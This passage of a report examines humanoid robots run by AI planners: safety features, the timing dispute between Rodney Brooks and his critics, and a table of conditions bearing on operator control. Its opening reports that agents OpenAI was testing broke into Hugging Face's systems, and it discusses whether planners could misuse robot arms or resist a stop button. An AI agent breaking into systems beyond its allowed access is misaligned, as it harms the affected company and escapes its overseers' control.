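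In July 2026, software agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The break-in is a good reason to restrict the tools that robots with similar planners can use, but it doesn't show that such a planner would misuse a robot's arms or resist its stop button.

Google DeepMind's new benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests for some of these risks. It measures whether a planner refuses to send unsafe commands to the movement model, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. These skills are useful, but Google DeepMind designed the test and also sells the planner.

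### Contact with people

Most of the humanoids now in paid work are kept apart from people or work among trained staff. Mint reported in July 2026 that humanoids were only starting to enter factories and warehouses, and that Agility's robots at a car-parts factory worked inside a Plexiglas cage. Neither protection would apply once 1X's NEO enters homes. The company told Deccan Herald that new mechanisms make NEO "uniquely safe and compliant around people".

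Planners can also help keep people safe. Hansen and Xu report that theirs halted a humanoid when a person came near and let it resume once the area was clear. Unlike an emergency stop, this kind of halt doesn't need a manual reset, so the robot starts moving again if the planner mistakenly classifies the area as clear. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that the feature "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

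The planner's timing is also imprecise. When Hansen and Xu tested how well it could identify the moment of a key event in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, it was off by 0.96 seconds on average. This is good enough to decide when to begin the next chore, but a robot walking at 1.5 m/s covers about 1.4 metres in that time.

### The dispute about timing

Rodney Brooks, who has built robots since the 1980s and co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, predicts that today's humanoids will be "long gone and mostly conveniently forgotten" in 15 years, Deccan Herald reports. He doubts that their hands will match human hands, and considers them unsafe to stand near because they can fall. He expects successful robots to have wheels and several arms, and probably not to be general-purpose.

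Brooks supports this with the history of earlier predictions. A self-driving car travelled on European roads in 1987, but people still work as drivers. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton predicted that software would make radiologists obsolete within five years, and radiologists still have jobs too. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, though, so the first example also shows that a technology can come into use after a long delay.

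Brooks doesn't count a good video as strong evidence. He once told a student that a finished dissertation fills one square on a sheet of graph paper, and that deployment, reliability and manufacturing fill the rest. By this standard, the 11 months at BMW are stronger evidence than the four minutes at the dishwasher. The strongest evidence against his view would be a robot hand that handles objects as well as a person does, and walking humanoids that work beside people for years without hurting them.

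Agility's technology chief, Pras Velagapudi, accepts many of Brooks's points but argues that a general-purpose robot can be valuable without human-level dexterity. If customers keep paying for such robots, that would be evidence for his view. Google DeepMind's figures fit both positions, because the humanoid hands were unreliable while the simple grippers already did fairly well.

Others expect progress to come mainly from software. Perlo and colleagues think that vision-language-action models could bring a "ChatGPT moment" for robotics, with sharp jumps in capability and deployment. Results from Ai and colleagues offer some support for this view. Removing the most varied 20% of the robot data from π0.7's training substantially lowered its performance on new tasks, while removing a random 20% lowered it much less. If varied data teaches robots to handle new tasks, a company that collects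 more of it can expect further gains. People who hold this view can cite rising success on unfamiliar tasks as evidence, even while the robots' hands remain clumsy. Their case would weaken if success on new tasks stopped improving as the data grew.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Brooks's argument about hands and falls concerns whether humanoids will be useful and safe enough to sell. An operator's ability to control a robot depends more on what the robot's planner can represent and what the robot can reach. A wheeled robot with crude grippers could still have a general planner, run for hours and share its model with thousands of others. Brooks's forecast is therefore reassuring about resistance only if he is right about robots staying narrow as well as about their hands. His forecast does affect how many robots we should expect, because few people will buy one that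 can't do the work. Morgan Stanley, by contrast, projects a billion humanoids by 2050, according to Mint.

The table gives the state of each condition in late 2026.

| Condition | Present state | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Success on unfamiliar tasks | Partly met: 60–80% on new tasks, with coaching for long ones | Ai and colleagues; maker's own tests |
| Success in unfamiliar homes | Partly met: good results in six unfamiliar rooms | Ai and colleagues; maker's own tests |
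| Long unattended work | Met for repeated short tasks; single tasks last minutes | Humanoid Guide, Sacra and Parada; mostly makers' claims |
| Little help from remote operators | Partly met: 92–96% autonomy in two businesses; homes still depend on remote staff | Physical Intelligence, RoboHorizon and eWeek; figures from the maker and its partners |
| Parameters that change in use | Frequent updates from makers; unsupervised learning in homes not established | Sacra on weekly updates; 1X for an unclear claim about NEO |
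| Many robots sharing one model | Tens to hundreds of general robots in the fleets with published figures | Sacra and Physical Intelligence; no independent count |
| Access to networks and tools | Met where a general planner runs the robot; developers choose the tools | Hansen and Xu; maker's documentation |
| Close contact with people | Limited in factories; beginning in homes | Mint and heise online; press reports of current use and planned deliveries |
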